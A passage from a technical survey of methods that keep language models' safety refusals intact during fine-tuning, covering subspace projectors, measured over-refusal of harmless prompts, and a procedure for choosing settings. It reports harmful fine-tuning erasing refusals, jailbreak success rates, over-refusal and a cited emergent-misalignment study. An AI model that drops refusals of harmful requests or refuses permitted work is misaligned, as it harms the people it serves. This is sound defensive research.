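For a small step, the improvement on the task is proportional to the inner product of the original step and the projected step. In the conflicting case, this product falls from 25 to 16, so the model makes 64% of the progress it would have made without the projection. In the other case, it loses nothing. The product equals the squared length of the projected step, so it can't be negative, which means a projection can slow learning but can't reverse it.

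The method should reduce task accuracy only slightly if task gradients overlap little with the safety subspace. Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that safety gradients occupy few dimensions while task gradients spread over many more. The two often point in opposing directions, though, so ordinary training still harms safety. Zhang, Hu and colleagues also found that one example is enough to estimate the main safety direction, much as *Safety at One Shot* did.

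In the reported experiments, SPF maintained task performance and recovered nearly all the original safety, even with harmful training data. It also withstood long training and jailbreak attacks. SPF comes with proofs that the task still converges and that the change in safety stays within a bound. An exact null-space projector instead guarantees that outputs on recorded prompts stay fixed. SPF lets those outputs change if the change appears to help refusal, so its protection depends on how well the safety gradients represent harmful requests in general.

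### Keeping safety training away from general ability

The same algebra can protect a model's general ability during safety training, which often makes a model worse at other things, an effect known as the alignment tax. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called NSPO that is meant to prevent this.

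They use reinforcement learning. The model writes several replies to each harmful prompt, Llama Guard scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring replies more likely. To protect general ability, they:

1. record each layer's inputs, K, on 1,000 examples of common-sense questions, maths and code;
2. compute KKᵀ and discard every eigenvector with an eigenvalue above 0.0005;
3. build a projector from the remaining eigenvectors and apply it to every safety gradient.

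The projector lets safety training change the model only along directions that general tasks hardly use. It replaces the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. Niu and colleagues argue that this penalty pulls the model back towards unsafe behaviour.

| Test | Llama3-8B-Instruct, before and after | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success, HarmBench | 7.5% → 0.2% | 13.8% → 0.5% |
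| Attack success, SORRY-Bench | 34.2% → 16.8% | 41.9% → 19.5% |
| Accuracy, GSM8K | 75.4% → 76.4% | 81.7% → 82.0% |
| Accuracy, MMLU | 63.8% → 63.6% | 71.7% → 71.7% |
| Win rate, AlpacaEval | 96.2% → 93.2% | 94.4% → 94.3% |

Most general scores barely changed, apart from Llama's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended instructions. Training with neither the projector nor the usual penalty improved safety but substantially reduced general ability. Training with only the penalty preserved general ability but lost much of the safety gain.

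Niu and colleagues describe their error margins as standard deviations over three runs. But the GSM8K margins for the two original models, ±1.20 and ±1.07, are almost exactly what the formula for sampling error gives for 1,319 problems. The margins therefore probably reflect the choice of test problems rather than differences between training runs, which could be larger.

In NSPO, protecting more directions reduces the model's safety rather than its ability. Lowering the eigenvalue threshold or using a larger number of general examples preserved ability better but weakened the safety training. Adding examples should have this effect with an absolute threshold, which protects more directions as the data grow.

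NSPO might also make safety training harder to undo. Each gradient of a weight matrix is a combination of the layer's inputs, so later training on similar general tasks would mostly change directions that NSPO did not change. But harmful prompts also have components along those directions, so the later training could still alter the model's response to them. The main experiments measure the models straight after safety training, so they don't test this.

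### Whether the comparisons hold with stronger baselines

A method's cost also depends on which version of the trained model the researcher picks. Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue that the choice should follow from the task. They trained LoRA with two adapter ranks and two sets of modules, saved the model after each of five passes over the data, and took the most accurate of the 20 versions. For Safe LoRA, they picked both the most accurate version and the safest. The results for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K were:

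| Version | Accuracy | Unsafe replies |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.9% | 5.1% |
| LoRA, most accurate | 68.5% | 6.9% |
| Safe LoRA, most accurate | 67.8% | 3.2% |
| Safe LoRA, safest | 49.7% | 2.5% |

The same method lowered accuracy by 0.7 points in one version and 18.7 in another. The safest version gave only about 13 fewer harmful replies out of 1,840, a difference that could easily be chance. Choosing a version by its harmful score alone can therefore lose most of the learning without making the model safer.

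Even among the most accurate versions, the change in accuracy from LoRA to Safe LoRA varied widely. In points, it was:

| Task | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3-4B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −3.1 | −0.7 | +6.3 | +4.8 |
| Science10k | −8.0 | −4.1 | +1.5 | −1.8 |
| ARC | −1.0 | 0.0 | −1.0 | +0.8 |
| BoolQ | −0.8 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.4 |

ARC answers are a single letter and BoolQ answers are yes or no, and accuracy on both changed by at most about one point. GSM8K and Science10k, a set of science questions, require written reasoning and had both larger gains and larger losses. This fits the idea that simple tasks have many solutions, but harder tasks don't always lose accuracy.

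Lower accuracy did not always come with better safety, either. For Qwen-3-8B on Science10k, the most accurate Safe LoRA version had 9.7% unsafe replies, compared with 5.7% for LoRA. On ARC, Safe LoRA cut Qwen-3-4B's unsafe replies from 48.7% to 5.8%, but much of that improvement may be a return to coherent replies. This is the case from the first section in which the judge marked single-letter answers as unsafe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring coherence alongside safety for this reason.

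The choice of harmful prompts can reverse the result. After LoRA training on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B was less harmful than the original model on SORRY-Bench but more harmful on a set of clearly malicious BeaverTails prompts. The choice of judge matters too. During Llama-3.2-1B's training on Alpaca, the share of unsafe replies fell between the first and fifth pass, while the share of replies that complied with the request rose overall.

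Kim and colleagues provide a tougher test of cost, because they compare each method with training all the weights. On GSM8K, this brought Llama-2-7B-Chat to 41.2%, far above the 23.8% that LoRA reached in the GuardSpace experiments. They also put five worked examples in each test prompt, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. The table shows the change in accuracy, in points, from unconstrained training on GSM8K or, for the two Llama 3 models, on harder problems from the MATH dataset:

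| Method | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AsFT | −21.5 | −17.5 | −13.8 | −6.5 | +4.3 | −33.1 |
| SafeDelta | −21.4 | −17.5 | −15.0 | −10.9 | −0.5 | −5.4 |
| RESTA | −4.3 | −1.7 | −1.0 | −1.6 | −0.5 | −11.9 |
| WSR-Tune | −2.2 | +3.6 | +0.9 | +1.6 | +3.5 | +1.1 |

AsFT lost 21.5 points on Llama-2-7B, or about 12 standard errors, although it had earlier seemed to lose no accuracy on GSM8K. SafeDelta, which keeps only selected parts of a finished update, lost almost the same amount. On Llama-2-13B, both methods scored exactly 28.43%. They may have blocked so much of the training that both models stayed close to the original.

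AsFT's penalty grows with the square of the update's length outside the alignment subspace. If a task needs an update ten times as long, the penalty is 100 times as large, so a setting that hardly affects light training could prevent heavier training. Yang and colleagues found that accuracy was stable for λ between 0.1 and 10 and fell above that. They also report good accuracy with full-weight training, so the two studies disagree. Differences in λ or the learning rate could explain this. RESTA's accuracy loss also varied. It was below five points on five of these models but far larger in *CSULoRA*'s tests.

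WSR-Tune, which freezes coefficients along harmful-prompt directions, lost little or no task accuracy here, but its advantage over freezing weights in the usual coordinates was smaller than in the earlier comparison. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, freezing the most safety-relevant weights in the usual coordinates gave an average attack success rate of 9.2% and an accuracy of 40.4%, while WSR-Tune gave 6.9% and 39.0%. Unconstrained training had an attack success rate of 20.8%, and most of the improvement over it came from choosing what to freeze, not from changing the coordinates.

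The small loss of accuracy on this model may not come from the frozen coefficients either. When Kim and colleagues froze 1% of them, accuracy was 38.8%, and when they froze 20%, it was 38.4%. If freezing caused the loss, the loss should have grown more than that. Noise could explain it, since 2.2 points is only slightly more than one standard error.

Kim and colleagues did not include GuardSpace in this comparison. Its small accuracy loss on GSM8K was measured after training on 900 maths problems, when the model still solved fewer than 30% of the test problems even without the projector. GuardSpace's null-space projector could reduce accuracy more when a larger dataset gives the model more to learn, as AsFT did in Kim and colleagues' experiments.

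## Over-refusal after constrained fine-tuning

A fine-tuned model can do its task well and refuse every harmful request but also refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, which makes it frustrating to use. The harmful score doesn't measure this because it covers only harmful prompts. Task accuracy often doesn't reflect it either, because maths problems and film reviews rarely resemble harmful requests.

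*AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compares methods that make a model refuse more often by changing its activations while it runs. One of these, called Surgical, raised the share of jailbreak attacks that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct resisted from 48% to 83%. On samples of 100 questions, accuracy went from 81% to 80% on GSM8K and from 45% to 48% on MATH. But the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the model answered fell from 92.4% to 62.0%, or 76 fewer answers out of 250, which tests of only attacks and maths would have missed.

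### How XSTest and OR-Bench measure over-refusal

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 handwritten safe prompts, 25 for each of ten ways a safe prompt can resemble an unsafe one. Some use a word with two meanings, as in "Where can I buy a can of coke?" Others have a harmless target, such as a fish to gut, or a harmless setting, such as a video game. The benchmark also includes 200 unsafe prompts, which are minimal edits of the safe ones, to detect models that answer everything.

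The replies were sorted by hand into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal, in which the model refuses but also answers. With its original system prompt, the instructions placed before a conversation, Llama-2-70b-chat fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partially refused 21.6%. Without the system prompt, these rates fell to 14% and 15.6%. A comparison before and after fine-tuning should therefore use the same system prompt and count partial refusals the same way.

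Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, created a larger test because XSTest had become too easy. Llama-3-70b, for example, answered nearly all of it. They built the test in three steps:

1. Mixtral 8x7B, a model with few safety restrictions, wrote 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories.
2. The same model rewrote each one as five harmless prompts that still sounded harmful.
3. Three other models judged the results, and a prompt stayed in if most of them considered it safe.

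This produced 80,000 prompts. About 1,000 of them, each refused by at least three of the largest or newest models, form a hard subset. A separate set contains 600 harmful prompts.

Cui and colleagues estimate that 1.8% of the prompts that pass the judges are actually harmful, or about 1,400 of the 80,000. Models are more likely to refuse harmful prompts, so the hard subset, which consists of prompts that several models refuse, could contain a higher share of them. A model that answers every hard prompt may therefore be too permissive.

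Across 32 models, Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between refusing the harmful prompts and refusing the hard harmless ones. They also found that many jailbreak defences significantly increased over-refusal. A higher refusal rate on harmful prompts is therefore a reason to check over-refusal.

Small changes in over-refusal are hard to detect with XSTest. With its 250 prompts, a rise from 4% to 8% is slightly less than two standard errors.

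### Preserving old refusals and creating new ones

A projector that keeps a model's response to harmful prompts unchanged will tend to preserve its mistaken refusals too. Harmless prompts that look harmful share much of their wording with harmful ones, and even maths prompts share some activation directions with them. Most of the activation from a harmless prompt that looks harmful can therefore lie inside the protected subspace.

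The three-input layer from the first section shows the effect. Its weights are W = (1, 1, 1), and the protected direction is u = (0.6, 0.8, 0). Suppose its output is a refusal score and the model refuses when the score is above 6. A harmless lookalike at (3, 4, −0.5) has 99% of its squared length along u. Training on a new task produces the update (−0.5, −0.5, 0.5), which would make the model more compliant. The projector changes this update to (−0.08, 0.06, 0.5).

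| Prompt | Score before tuning | With the ordinary update | With the projected update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, recorded (3, 4, 0) | 7, refuses | 3.5, answers | 7, refuses |
| Harmless lookalike (3, 4, −0.5) | 6.5, refuses | 2.75, answers | 6.25, refuses |
| Ordinary task (1, 0, 2) | 3, answers | 3.5, answers | 3.92, answers |

Ordinary fine-tuning reduces over-refusal because the model stops refusing the harmless lookalike, but it also stops refusing the harmful prompt. The projector preserves both refusals. Training could still correct the mistaken one, since an update of (0, 0, 1.2) would lower the lookalike's score to 5.9 and leave the harmful prompt's at 7. But if the training data contain no lookalikes, nothing in particular favors that update.

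Leakage can also create new refusals. A lookalike at (3, 4, −1.5) scores 5.5 before tuning and gets an answer. The update (0, 0, −0.5), which the projector permits, would raise its score to 6.25, causing a refusal. The projector makes such changes smaller but can't rule them out.

Methods that push a model towards refusal can cause much more over-refusal. Lee and colleagues tried to repair models that had lost their refusals by adding the original model's refusal direction back to the hidden states in a band of layers. In one setting, this raised Qwen2.5-14B's refusal of harmful prompts to 98%, compared with 99% originally. But the repaired model also refused 66% of harmless prompts that weren't chosen to sound dangerous, while the original refused none of them. On Llama-3.1-8B, the best setting restored refusal to only 37%.

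Their other repair, which deletes the top two directions of the harmful update, didn't have this problem. Averaged over 12 runs on three models, the results were:

| Model state | Refusal, AdvBench | Refusal, HarmBench | Refusal, StrongREJECT | Over-refusal, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.5% | 88.2% | 93.8% | 3.5% |
| After harmful fine-tuning | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Repaired | 94.0% | 81.3% | 81.8% | 0.8% |

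The repair removes part of what made the model compliant and adds nothing that promotes refusal. Over-refusal stayed below its original level, but so did refusal of harmful prompts, especially on StrongREJECT, so the repaired models may just be slightly more compliant than the originals.

In Lee and colleagues' test with five harmful examples in 100, freezing layers 0–17 of Llama-3.1-8B also lowered over-refusal on XSTest from 6% to 0%, while preserving most refusals of harmful prompts. In the toy example, the lookalike's score is closer to the threshold than the harmful prompt's, so a small disturbance would reverse the mistaken refusal before the correct one. A projector with some leakage might reduce over-refusal in the same way.

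SPF could have the opposite effect because it does not alter training steps that strengthen refusal, and the increases could add up over a long run.

### Which constraint studies test for it

In the GuardSpace paper, Zhang and colleagues report harmful scores, attack success rates and task accuracy, but no test of over-refusal in the main text or appendices. A large increase in over-refusal seems unlikely because GuardSpace doesn't push the model towards refusal, but its low harmful score can't confirm this.

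Preserving the original behaviour may itself be a problem with Llama-2, the model in most of their experiments, because a constraint that worked perfectly could keep all of the model's refusals of harmless prompts. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *ProSafePrune* that Llama-2-7B answered only 11% of a sample of OR-Bench's hard prompts and 66% of XSTest's safe prompts.

Lee and colleagues measure over-refusal for both layer freezing and weight repair. They recommend five checks for any defence, including testing it on harmless prompts, and the Qwen repair is an example of why that check is needed.

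*RefusalGuard* (2026) presents a method that aims to preserve the geometry of refusal during fine-tuning, and reports attack success rates after training on ten harmful examples. It takes preserved safety in this setting as evidence that a method protects the representations behind refusal rather than merely trading away capability. A low attack success rate alone can't support that conclusion, because a model that refuses indiscriminately would also have a low rate.

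Zhang and colleagues built a GuardSpace projector from OR-Bench prompts, but they don't say which part of OR-Bench they used. If they used the harmless prompts, then lookalikes alone can define a subspace that preserves refusal, and the projector also kept the model's responses to them unchanged, including its mistaken refusals. If they used the harmful prompts, the result isn't evidence about lookalikes.

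The source of the default projector is also unclear. Zhang and colleagues name RealToxicityPrompts, a set of unfinished sentences, but their citation and download link both lead to SORRY-Bench, a test of whether models refuse unsafe requests. Anyone reproducing the method would need to check which set the code loads.

### ProSafePrune removes what lookalikes share with harmful prompts

Chen and colleagues reduce over-refusal by editing the weights once, without training. For each weight matrix W in the chosen layers, they:

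1. record the outputs on 200 harmful prompts, 200 ordinary harmless prompts and 200 lookalikes from OR-Bench, averaged over the tokens of each prompt;
2. take the 16 leading directions for each group;
3. build matrices H, S and L, which keep only the part of a vector inside the harmful, ordinary harmless and lookalike subspaces respectively;
4. compute Ω = (I − S)HL and replace W with W − cΩW, where the strength c is between 0 and 1.

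The factors of Ω apply from right to left. L selects the part of the output that lookalikes use, H keeps the part of this that harmful prompts also use, and I − S removes what ordinary prompts need.

Suppose a layer's output has three numbers, which measure general content, alarming words and harmful intent. Only the first is nonzero for ordinary prompts, the first two are for lookalikes, and all three are for harmful prompts. The model refuses if the sum of the second and third numbers, the refusal score, is more than 0.5. A lookalike at (5, 1, 0) scores 1 and a harmful prompt at (5, 1, 1) scores 2, so the model refuses both. With c = 1, Ω sets the second number to zero. The lookalike's score falls to 0 and the harmful prompt's to 1, so the model now refuses only the harmful prompt. Without L, the edit would also set the third number to zero, and the model would answer both.

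Leaving out L had a similar effect in Llama-2-7B. Compliance on OR-Bench's hard prompts rose from 73.0% with the full method to 90.5%, but refusal fell from 98.5% to 79.5% on AdvBench and from 94% to 71% on JailbreakBench, another set of harmful prompts.

To choose the layers, Chen and colleagues measure how well the three groups separate. For each activation, they compute (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is its average distance to its own group and b is its smallest average distance to another group. The score peaks in the middle layers of Llama-2-7B, but only at about 0.06 on a scale that goes up to 1, so it is a weak guide on its own. They then test 5 to 10 layers around the peak on 50 prompts.

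The layers chosen this way were 13–16 in Llama-2-7B, 19–22 in Llama-3-8B and 16 alone in Qwen2.5-7B. Layers 15 and 16 of Llama-2-7B and all four of the Llama-3-8B layers lie above the bands that the scaling experiments identified in those models (6–14 and 6–12, respectively). In Llama-2-7B, editing layers 13–16 raised compliance on the hard prompts from 11% to 73%, while editing the first four layers raised it to only 14% and editing the last four to only 13%. Editing a single type of module in the middle layers also did much less than editing all types. The value matrices had the largest effect on their own, at 30.5%.

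The choice of rank 16 was based on the overlap between the harmful and lookalike subspaces in Qwen2.5-7B, measured as the average cosine of the angles between them. The overlap was smallest between ranks 10 and 20. Many pairs of prompt sets would probably show such a minimum, because at low ranks both subspaces contain mainly what nearly all prompts share, and at high ranks even unrelated subspaces overlap more. A direct test on Llama-2-7B is better evidence for rank 16. Ranks 4 and 8 gave high compliance on lookalike prompts but weakened refusal of harmful ones, and ranks above 16 also did worse than 16.

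The main results, before and after the edit, were:

| Model | Hard OR-Bench prompts answered | Safe XSTest prompts answered | AdvBench prompts refused | JailbreakBench prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 11.0% → 73.0% | 66.0% → 88.8% | 100% → 98.5% | 96% → 94% |
| Llama-2-70B | 6.5% → 68.5% | 67.2% → 81.2% | 100% → 98.5% | 90% → 86% |
| Llama-3-8B | 33.0% → 71.0% | 94.8% → 99.2% | 99.0% → 96.5% | 95% → 93% |
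| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.5% → 91.0% | 96.0% → 96.4% | 99.5% → 98.5% | 92% → 88% |

The gains are large in models that refused a lot to begin with. XSTest is a more independent test than OR-Bench, which was also the source of the lookalike subspace. The loss of safety is small but probably real. JailbreakBench refusals fell in six of the seven models that Chen and colleagues tested, with an average drop of 2.3 points across all seven.

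General ability didn't noticeably decline. Llama-2-7B's accuracy rose from 37.1% to 39.6% on MMLU, from 49% to 53% on CommonsenseQA and from 23% to 25.5% on GSM8K. Each test had only 200 to 280 questions, so each gain is within one standard error.

Later training can undo the edit. Chen and colleagues trained the edited Llama-2-7B on lookalikes paired with refusals. The edit had lowered a classifier's average estimate of the chance that a lookalike was harmful from 68.1% to 49.3%, and this training raised it to 70.9%. They did not fine-tune the edited models on an ordinary task, so we don't know whether over-refusal would stay lower after that kind of training.

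### AlphaSteer keeps a push towards refusal away from harmless prompts

AlphaSteer leaves the weights alone and changes the hidden state h in some middle layers while the model runs. The new state is

h + cΔPh,

where P is a projector that removes the directions harmless prompts use, Δ is a fitted matrix and c sets the strength. For a harmless prompt, Ph is close to zero, so the state hardly changes. For a harmful prompt, ΔPh should equal the refusal direction, which is the average activation on harmful prompts that the model refused minus the average on those it answered.

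Sheng and colleagues build P from the last-token activations of 14,000 harmless prompts, then fit Δ to 2,000 harmful prompts by least squares, with a penalty on large values.

They treat the smallest p% of eigenvalues as zero, because exact zeros are as unlikely here as in GuardSpace. They say p is typically 0.6. If that is a fraction, the projector leaves about 2,460 of Llama-3.1-8B's 4,096 directions free and protects about 1,640. If it is a percentage, only about 25 directions stay free. The first reading seems more natural but is worth checking against their public code. They chose p and the layers by comparing the size of the push on harmless and malicious prompts. The two groups separated better in deeper layers and when more directions were free.

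Sheng and colleagues tested seven jailbreak attacks. As a control, they added the same refusal direction to every prompt. Each cell gives the result before the change, with AlphaSteer and with the control:

| Model | Attacks resisted | Safe XSTest prompts answered | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0 / 91.9 / 100% | 92.4 / 91.2 / 4.0% | 81 / 84 / 65% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.6 / 97.3 / 100% | 97.2 / 95.6 / 71.6% | 96 / 95 / 1% |
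| Gemma-2-9B | 24.7 / 98.2 / 99.4% | 82.0 / 79.2 / 6.0% | 79 / 79 / 0% |

The projector prevented nearly all the over-refusal that the control caused. XSTest compliance fell in every model, but only by three to seven prompts out of 250. Measuring over-refusal takes more than one kind of harmless prompt. In the control, Llama still solved 65% of the maths problems while refusing almost every lookalike, but Qwen answered most lookalikes and solved almost no maths problems.

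Sheng and colleagues did not use OR-Bench's harder prompts. Many of the attacks also wrap the request in a role-play, a code or an editing task, so AlphaSteer's push toward refusal could be partly a response to this unusual format. Testing harmless requests in the same templates would show whether AlphaSteer refuses those too.

### Where lookalikes belong in the recording

For a method like AlphaSteer, lookalikes belong among the harmless prompts used to compute P. In the three-number example, if P is computed only from ordinary prompts, it removes only the first number. The smallest Δ that gives the harmful prompt (5, 1, 1) the full push then uses the second and third numbers equally, so the lookalike (5, 1, 0) gets half the push. If P is computed from lookalikes too, it also removes the second number. The harmful prompt can still get the full push through the third number, and the lookalike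 gets none. But if harmful prompts had no direction of their own, adding lookalikes would make P remove every direction Δ could use to push them.

AlphaSteer's harmless set may already include some prompts that resemble harmful ones. It contains 4,000 prompts from CoCoNot, a dataset about when models should decline requests. Sheng and colleagues describe these prompts only as benign and don't report results without them, so the prompts' effect is unknown.

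A projector like GuardSpace's preserves the model's current responses to the prompts in its recording. Adding lookalikes that the original model answers should therefore help prevent new refusals, though the projector would have to protect more directions. If the original model wrongly refuses a lookalike, adding it would preserve that refusal. For a model like Llama-2, it would make more sense to reduce over-refusal first, for example with ProSafePrune, and then record the edited model's activations to build the projector.

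Leaving the directions that lookalikes share with harmful prompts unprotected lets training change them freely, which is riskier than removing them. ProSafePrune removes such directions with little loss of safety. In the three-number example, deleting the second number leaves the harmful prompt with a score of 1, so the model still refuses. But if training changes the weight on that number from 1 to −0.6, the score falls to 0.4 and the model answers.

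None of these options has been tested in ordinary task training under a constraint. A fair experiment would build one projector from harmful prompts alone and another from harmful prompts and lookalikes, with the same k. It would then measure over-refusal in the original model, after ordinary LoRA, and after training with each projector. The ordinary LoRA comparison is needed because fine-tuning could reduce over-refusal even without a constraint.

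## Choosing rank, layers and modules together

The rank a model needs depends on which layers and modules have projectors, and the rank in turn affects which of them can go without. No combination from the experiments above is sure to work on a new model and dataset, so users have to search for one. They start with two reference runs and full protection, then try less protection and pick a setting by a rule fixed in advance.

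### Two reference runs

The user first measures the original model's harmful score, over-refusal, task accuracy and coherence. For coherence, Vishnubhotla and colleagues use perplexity, which measures how unlikely a text is according to another language model, in their case GPT-2. The system prompt, judge and sampling settings should then stay the same throughout. Vishnubhotla and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing the sampling temperature alone substantially affected measured safety.

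The second run omits the constraint but uses the same data, adapters, starting values, learning rate and number of passes as the constrained runs. It measures how much harm a constraint could prevent and how much accuracy it could lose. If fine-tuning without a constraint does no harm, the later comparisons can't show whether a constraint works. Lee and colleagues left out a Mistral model because it refused only 16% to 18% of harmful prompts before fine-tuning. They also couldn't judge layer freezing on OLMo-2-13B with five or ten harmful examples, because unrestricted training on so few examples did not remove the model's refusals.

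### Three sets of prompts

The user needs one set of harmful prompts to build the subspace, another to compare settings and a third for the final test. The user also needs two sets each of lookalikes and task examples, one to compare settings and one for the final test.

Leakage on the recorded prompts can be close to zero even if the projector fails on all others, so the first set can't be used to compare settings. The second set becomes unreliable because the user picks the setting that did best on it. Suppose the limit is a harmful score of 5%, and ten settings all have a true score of 7%. On 250 prompts, each has about a one in ten chance of scoring below 5%. If the errors were independent, at least one of the ten would score below 5% about two times in three. The real chance is lower because the settings share the same prompts, but it is still high enough to justify keeping a third set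 unused until the end.

*Beyond Average Safety* (2026), for example, takes its safety examples from the training part of BeaverTails and tests on 700 harmful prompts from the test part. No prompt appears in both, but the two parts probably share topics and style, so adding prompts from a second source to the final set would make the test harder.

### From full protection to less

The search starts with a projector on every trained module, because the guarantee for the recorded prompts holds only if every trained module has one. A coarse sweep of the rank, such as 32, 128, 512 and 2,048, is enough at first. If one value fails and the next passes, the user can try another between them.

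Neighbouring values often give similar results. When Kim and colleagues raised the share of frozen coefficients from 1% to 20%, average attack success stayed between 5.6% and 6.9%. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) varied a projection rank and a loss weight together, and both safety and the response to harmless prompts stayed similar across a broad range around the default rank of 10. These results support starting with a coarse sweep, but they don't support any particular rank for a null-space projector, because both methods differ from one.

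The user can also preview each rank k without further training, by multiplying the unconstrained run's finished update by the projector for that k and measuring the leakage on held-out harmful prompts. Training with the projector in place will produce a different update, so the preview can rule out only ranks that are clearly too small.

Next, the user removes the projectors from one group of modules at a time and lets that group train freely. In a 32-layer model with seven modules per layer, testing every module separately would take 224 runs, while testing four blocks of eight layers and seven module types would take only 11. If accuracy with full protection is already about the same as without a constraint, there is little reason to remove any projectors.

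To decide which group to release first, the user can calculate how much of the unconstrained update survives the projector in each module:

‖DP‖² / ‖D‖².

Ponkshe and colleagues call a similar quantity the energy-kept ratio. A low value means that the projector blocks most of what the module would have learned, so releasing that module may recover the most accuracy. But energy is only a rough guide, since they found that updates with equal energy could affect behaviour differently. Two groups that are safe to release separately may be unsafe together because their changes can interact, so the user has to test the combination too.

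### The decision rule

The user picks the setting with the highest task accuracy among those whose harmful score and over-refusal stay within preset margins of the original model's.

Researchers state the safety condition differently. Zhang and colleagues limit how much the response to any harmful prompt may change. Kim and colleagues let the average loss on safety examples exceed the original model's by at most a set amount. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps attack success below a threshold. A model that starts above a fixed threshold may be unable to meet it, while a very safe model can get worse and still pass. The rule here therefore compares each setting with the original model, as Kim and colleagues do, but uses the model's actual replies rather than its loss. It also limits over-refusal, which none of these three conditions does.

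The margins should reflect how much harm the user can accept, and the user should set them before seeing any results. When Lee and colleagues looked for the smallest successful repair, they required at least 80% of the original refusal rate and allowed over-refusal to rise by at most ten points. A model that originally refused 96% of harmful prompts would pass with 77%. That may be enough to show that a repair has an effect, but it is a loose standard for a model in public use. Very tight margins need large test sets because of sampling noise. With 250 prompts, a margin of two points is only five replies.

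The numbers in this example are invented. The original model has a harmful score of 3%, over-refusal of 6% and task accuracy of 40%. Fine-tuning without a constraint changes these to 38%, 3% and 62%. The user lets the harmful score rise by two points and over-refusal by three, so the limits are 5% and 9%.

| Protected rank | Released group | Harmful score | Over-refusal | Task accuracy | Within both limits |
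|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | None | 12% | 4% | 61% | No |
| 128 | None | 4% | 6% | 57% | Yes |
| 512 | None | 3% | 6% | 54% | Yes |
| 2,048 | None | 3% | 6% | 44% | Yes |
| 128 | Value modules | 9% | 5% | 60% | No |
| **512** | **Value modules** | **5%** | **7%** | **59%** | **Yes** |
| 512 | Down modules | 2% | 14% | 58% | No |
| 512 | Layers 0–7 | 17% | 4% | 60% | No |

The most accurate setting, k = 32, fails because its harmful score is too high. The setting with the lowest harmful score, which releases the down modules, fails because the model refuses too many harmless requests. The rule selects k = 512 with the value modules released, which keeps 19 of the 22 points that unconstrained training gains.

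A user who chose the rank first would have picked k = 128, the most accurate fully protected setting that passes. Releasing the value modules at that rank exceeds the harm limit, so the search would have ended at 57% accuracy. It is therefore worth trying the releases at the next higher rank too. However, the difference between 57% and 59% could easily be noise. If repeated training runs don't confirm it, k = 128 with nothing released is the better choice because it keeps the guarantee for the recorded prompts.

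Adding the measurements into one score can lead to a different choice of setting. Kim and colleagues add the reduction in attack success to the change in accuracy, both relative to unconstrained training. With harmful scores in place of attack success, the selected setting gets 33 − 3 = 30 points and the setting with the down modules released gets 36 − 4 = 32. The second setting scores higher because the sum doesn't include over-refusal. A method can also get a high total without reducing attack success. In their results for Qwen-2.5-7B, AsFT had the second-highest total of nine methods because its accuracy was 4.3 points higher than without a constraint, even though its attack success was also slightly higher.

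### When a limit must hold with high confidence

When the measured score is 5%, the true score may be higher. *Risk-Controlling Model Selection via Guided Bayesian Optimization* (2023) describes a stricter approach called Learn then Test, which Angelopoulos and colleagues proposed in 2021. Learn then Test treats each setting as breaking the limit until the data make this unlikely. Testing many settings raises the chance of wrongly accepting one, so the procedure must correct for the number of tests.

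*Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) reduces the number of tests by using two sets of data. The user first discards every setting that another one dominates on the first set. One setting dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one (*Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection*, 2026). In the grid, k = 512 with nothing released dominates k = 2,048, and k = 32 dominates the setting with layers 0–7 released. The user then ranks the remaining settings from lowest to highest estimated risk, tests them in that order on the second set, and stops at the first failure. Because the order is fixed beforehand, each test can use the full error allowance.

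Suppose the final test has 1,000 harmful prompts and 1,000 lookalikes, and gives the same rates as the grid. To be 95% confident that the true harmful score is below 5%, the user could see at most 38 unsafe replies, or 3.8%. The settings at 4% and 5% would fail. The best remaining setting would be k = 512 with nothing released, which is five points less accurate than the earlier choice.

### Matched controls

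A setting can pass the rule for reasons unrelated to the subspace. Three controls test the most likely ones.

A **random subspace control** protects the same number of directions in the same modules as the safety subspace, but the directions are random. It tests whether the harmful prompts were needed to build the projector.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports a related experiment that used a random subspace as a control. Training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on narrow bad advice made 27.7% of its answers to unrelated questions misaligned. Removing a chosen subspace from the model's activations throughout training lowered this to 0%, while removing a random subspace of the same rank made no difference. But removing the chosen subspace also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was trained on. Task accuracy therefore needs a separate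 test, even when the chosen subspace outperforms a random one.

A random subspace usually captures much less of the activations' energy than the leading directions do. With 4,096 input dimensions, 512 random directions hold an eighth of the energy on average, while the leading 512 may hold nearly all of it. If the random subspace does worse, this difference may be the reason, rather than any link to harm. The leading directions of ordinary prompts, at the same rank, are a stronger control. Several random draws are better than one, since a single draw can be unusual.

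If the chosen setting protects only some layers, a control can protect the same number of layers elsewhere in the network, with the same rank and module types. This tests whether the layers' position matters or only their number. The published safety layers failed this test when Lee and colleagues trained on 100 harmful examples. For a released group, the control releases another group of equal size at the same rank.

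**An update shrunk to the same size.** A constraint often makes the update smaller, and a smaller update usually does less damage. For this control, the user multiplies the unconstrained update in each module by

‖D_constrained‖ / ‖D_unconstrained‖.

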